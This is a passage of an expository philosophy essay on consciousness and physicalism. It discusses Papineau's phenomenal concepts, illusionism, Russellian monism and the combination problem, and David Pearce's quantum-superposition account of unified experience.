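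Papineau can reply that ordinary evidence gives good reason to believe that pain is identical to certain brain activity, even though nobody can deduce the identity. The two occur together. If pain makes people pull their hands away, and physical causes fully account for the movement, then pain is presumably one of those causes.

Papineau's explanation of why people doubt the identity is less convincing. Sundström (2008) argues in *Papineau on the problem of consciousness* that the explanation predicts doubts where nobody has them. For example, the phrase "the experience I had at the dentist" needn't bring back any pain, but nobody infers that it refers to something painless. Papineau has since become open to several other explanations.

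Yetter-Chappell thinks physicalists who rely on phenomenal concepts should expect the deduction to be possible after all. The argument uses an imaginary woman, Mary*, who differs from Mary only in how her brain stores information. She has a file that describes the brain state people are in when they see red. When she sees red herself, that state becomes part of a second file, much as a word goes between quotation marks. In a simplified case, the state is a triangle of active cells, and the description consists of the rows 00100, 01110 and 11111, in which the 1s form a triangle. Mary*'s brain can compare the two files and find that they match, which they wouldn't if either were different. She would then judge immediately that this experience is that physical state.

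Yetter-Chappell contrasts this with a brain that has a built-in list of which feelings go with which states. Such a list could just as easily be wrong, but Mary*'s match depends on the state itself. Mary* has to see red to acquire the concept, but Yetter-Chappell argues that her judgement is justified by the match rather than by having seen red. Her judgement would then count as something she can work out by reasoning. If physicalism is true, an ideal reasoner could reason from physics to experience, but the rest of us can't, because of how our brains happen to work.

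A critic might say that Mary* has only a strong hunch, because the matching happens unconsciously. Yetter-Chappell answers that people know simple rules of logic are valid without being aware of how they know. The example can't convince a dualist, because a zombie with Mary*'s brain would make the same match. Yetter-Chappell doesn't claim that it could, but assumes physicalism and aims to move physicalists from Papineau's position to something closer to Tomasik's.

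Papineau holds that a complete physical description would include everything that exists but leave out a way of thinking about some of it, as a biography of Samuel Clemens might never use the name Mark Twain. The description can be approximate, but the state it identifies with an experience has to exist. If C-fibre firing turned out to be as unreal as caloric, pain could not be identical to it.

### Errors in introspection

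The philosopher Patrick Lewtas argues that one thing can't have two different representations that are both complete and accurate. If the pain of a burn is a brain state, then a neuroscientist's description and the sufferer's introspection represent the same thing in very different ways. By Lewtas's principle, at least one of them is incomplete or inaccurate.

The principle is too strong. In Fitelson's example of two competing theories, the quantities u and v gave one complete and accurate description of a pair of velocities, and p and q gave another. But anyone who knew u and v could calculate p and q, and vice versa. A better principle would be that if two representations of a thing are both complete and accurate, each can be deduced from the other. Papineau could satisfy this version by saying that introspection is incomplete, since someone in pain learns how it feels but nothing about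 nerve fibres.

Pereboom considers the possibility that introspection is inaccurate. A ripe tomato looks as if a simple red quality covers its surface, but as far as physicists can tell, the surface only reflects some wavelengths of light more than others. In the same way, introspection may represent the experience of seeing red as having a quality the experience lacks. If so, when Mary left her room, she would gain a new way of misrepresenting her own brain rather than learn a new fact. Pereboom treats this only as an open possibility, and he also takes Russellian monism seriously.

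Keith Frankish goes further and defends illusionism, the view that experiences only seem to have felt qualities. Reducing Suffering quotes his suggestion that all we need to explain is "our dispositions to judge that our experiences have classic qualia". Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, which philosophers have traditionally considered private, indescribable and intrinsic. Frankish denies that experiences have these qualities, but not that people have experiences in some sense.

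Critics answer that seeming to be in pain is already being in pain. When a straight stick looks bent in water, the appearance is real even though the bend isn't, and an illusion of pain would apparently still hurt. Frankish can say that "seeming" means only that the brain represents itself as having the quality, and that it can do so wrongly, as a faulty fuel gauge can read full when the tank is empty. This reply is coherent, but accepting it means doubting something that seems more certain to people than any theory of the brain.

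Carroll gives a reason to doubt that a complete physical description would leave experience out. If someone asked a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person without experience, whether it was conscious, it would introspect and say yes. If its report is wrong, it is unclear why we should trust our own, which the same brain processes produce. Chalmers answers that his evidence is his experience, which the zombie lacks, and not his report of it. Whether this answer succeeds depends on whether people know their experiences through anything more than the brain processes a zombie would share.

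Byrne explains in *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent* that James Tartaglia, a physicalist, thinks phenomenal concepts conflict with physicalism and concludes that they misrepresent experience. Tartaglia thinks physicalists should therefore give up these concepts and return to the identity theory that U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart defended in the 1950s. Place had warned against a related mistake. People who see a green after-image may infer that something in their mind is green, but it follows only that their experience is like the one they have when they look at something green.

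Byrne replies that phenomenal concepts are "metaphysically neutral", so thinking of pain by how it feels doesn't imply that pain is physical or that it isn't. This seems right, for the reason Stoljar gives about velvet. If a feeling doesn't reveal what it consists of, it doesn't reveal that it is nonphysical either.

If Pereboom or Frankish is right, physicists have no reason to add felt qualities to their theories, just as chemists have no reason to add phlogiston. Tartaglia also places the error in how people think about experience, not in physics. The physics can be approximate, as long as it is good enough to explain why brains misrepresent themselves.

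### Russellian monism

Russellian monists agree with Chalmers that physics describes only structure, but they think physical things have more to them than structure. Physics leaves out the intrinsic nature of matter, and nobody knows how experience fits into the physical world. Russellian monists try to solve both problems by proposing that the intrinsic nature of matter is experience or helps constitute it.

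The proposal fits the thought experiments well. A zombie world would have the same structure as ours, but its matter would have a different intrinsic nature or none. Mary knew every truth about structure but not the intrinsic nature of the things in a brain. Whether the proposal is a kind of physicalism depends on how one defines "physical". Chalmers suggests that it may fit the letter of materialism but not its spirit.

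Some Russellian monists are panpsychists, who hold that even electrons have very simple experiences. Others think electrons have "protophenomenal" properties, which aren't experiences themselves but together form experiences when enough particles combine in the right way. Their view avoids the odd claim that it feels like something to be an electron, though nobody can say what protophenomenal properties are like.

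Chalmers connects the intrinsic nature of matter to experience by suggesting that experience may be the only intrinsic property we know directly. A single known example doesn't justify concluding that the intrinsic nature of all matter involves experience. Still, brains consist of the same kinds of particles as everything else, which makes the inference from brains to other matter less arbitrary than it would otherwise be.

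Russellian monism requires physics to leave something out, but it doesn't require any error, and finding errors wouldn't support it.

The main difficulty is the combination problem, which William James raised in 1890. If twelve people each think as hard as they can about one word of a sentence, none of them thinks the whole sentence. Similarly, it is unclear how countless tiny experiences in a brain could add up to one person's experience of a concert. Chalmers says one might expect "a disunified, jagged collection of phenomenal spikes", and he considers this the most serious problem for the view. The ingredients also seem too few, since atoms consist mainly of electrons and two kinds of quark, but people experience a huge variety of colours, smells and pains.

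Panpsychists also face a new version of the zombie argument. If we can imagine all the physical facts without any experience, we can apparently also imagine all the tiny experiences without the experience of the concert. Anyone who concludes from the first case that experience isn't physical should conclude from the second that it doesn't consist of tiny experiences. Defenders of protophenomenal properties can reply that nobody can judge what unknown properties would add up to. But Stoljar can say the same about undiscovered physical properties, without having to distinguish structure from intrinsic nature.

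Some Russellian monists try to avoid the problem by treating experience as the intrinsic nature of whole brain states rather than of particles. Chalmers objects that if particles already account for everything that happens in a brain, an additional nature of the whole brain would have no effects. If it did, the particles in brains would have to depart from the known laws, so the view would amount to a form of dualism.

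Carroll objects that Russellian monism gives experience no influence on behaviour, because it leaves the equations of physics unchanged. He calls views of this kind "passive mentalism" and argues that they make a person in effect a zombie carrying a sealed box of "mental stuff". Nothing in the box could make the person cry at a funeral or propose marriage.

Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain produces experience as a by-product with no physical effects. A strong objection is that pain would then play no part in causing people's reports of pain. Chalmers concedes that on this view it seems a lucky coincidence that the reports match the pains. Russellian monists can answer that experience isn't an addition to matter, so it has all the effects that matter has. They can compare physical structure to the shape of a key and experience to its metal. The shape explains why the key opens a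 lock, but it can't turn anything unless some metal has that shape.

The key also illustrates the problem with this answer. A brass key and a steel key of the same shape open the same locks, so the metal doesn't explain which locks a key opens. Suppose another quality, such as the taste of honey, could have played the role that pain plays in the brain. People would still pull their hands away from hot stoves, so the fact that burns hurt wouldn't explain why they do it.

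Hedda Hassel Mørch, who defends panpsychism, argues that no other quality could play pain's role, because pain by its nature makes people try to avoid it. If she is right, the painfulness of burns does explain why people try to avoid them. But her view conflicts with Lewis's idea that basic properties could have swapped roles, which was one reason for thinking that physics can't identify intrinsic natures.

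### Pearce's non-materialist physicalism

David Pearce's physicalistic idealism is a version of Russellian monism that depends more heavily on physics. He also calls it non-materialist physicalism, because he keeps the equations of physics but takes them to describe experience.

Pearce looks to quantum theory to solve the combination problem. If neurons were as separate as James's twelve people, he argues, a brain would contain at most many separate bits of experience. But quantum theory allows many particles to share a single state, as the two electrons in a helium atom do. Pearce proposes that neurons in different parts of the brain briefly form superpositions, and that each superposition is a unified experience.

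In 2000 Max Tegmark calculated that surrounding molecules would disrupt such superpositions within about 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, depending on what is in superposition. A nerve signal lasts about a thousandth of a second, at least ten billion times longer, so many scientists conclude that these superpositions can't matter for thought. Pearce accepts that they are very brief and suggests that experience is a rapid series of them. A series of film frames also looks continuous, but only because the viewer's visual system is too slow to tell the frames apart, and Pearce's account has no slower viewer to watch the series.

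Like other Russellian monists, Pearce thinks the equations of physics leave open what matter is in itself. But his view also requires quantum theory to be right about objects as large as neurons, whereas most of the others could accept that the theory is only an approximation.

Pearce thinks experimenters could test his proposal by looking for quantum interference in networks of neurons. A positive result wouldn't show that superpositions in neurons involve experience, because quantum theory without collapse already predicts brief superpositions in any warm object, including a cup of tea. A reliable negative result would be more informative, because without the superpositions Pearce would have no solution to the combination problem.
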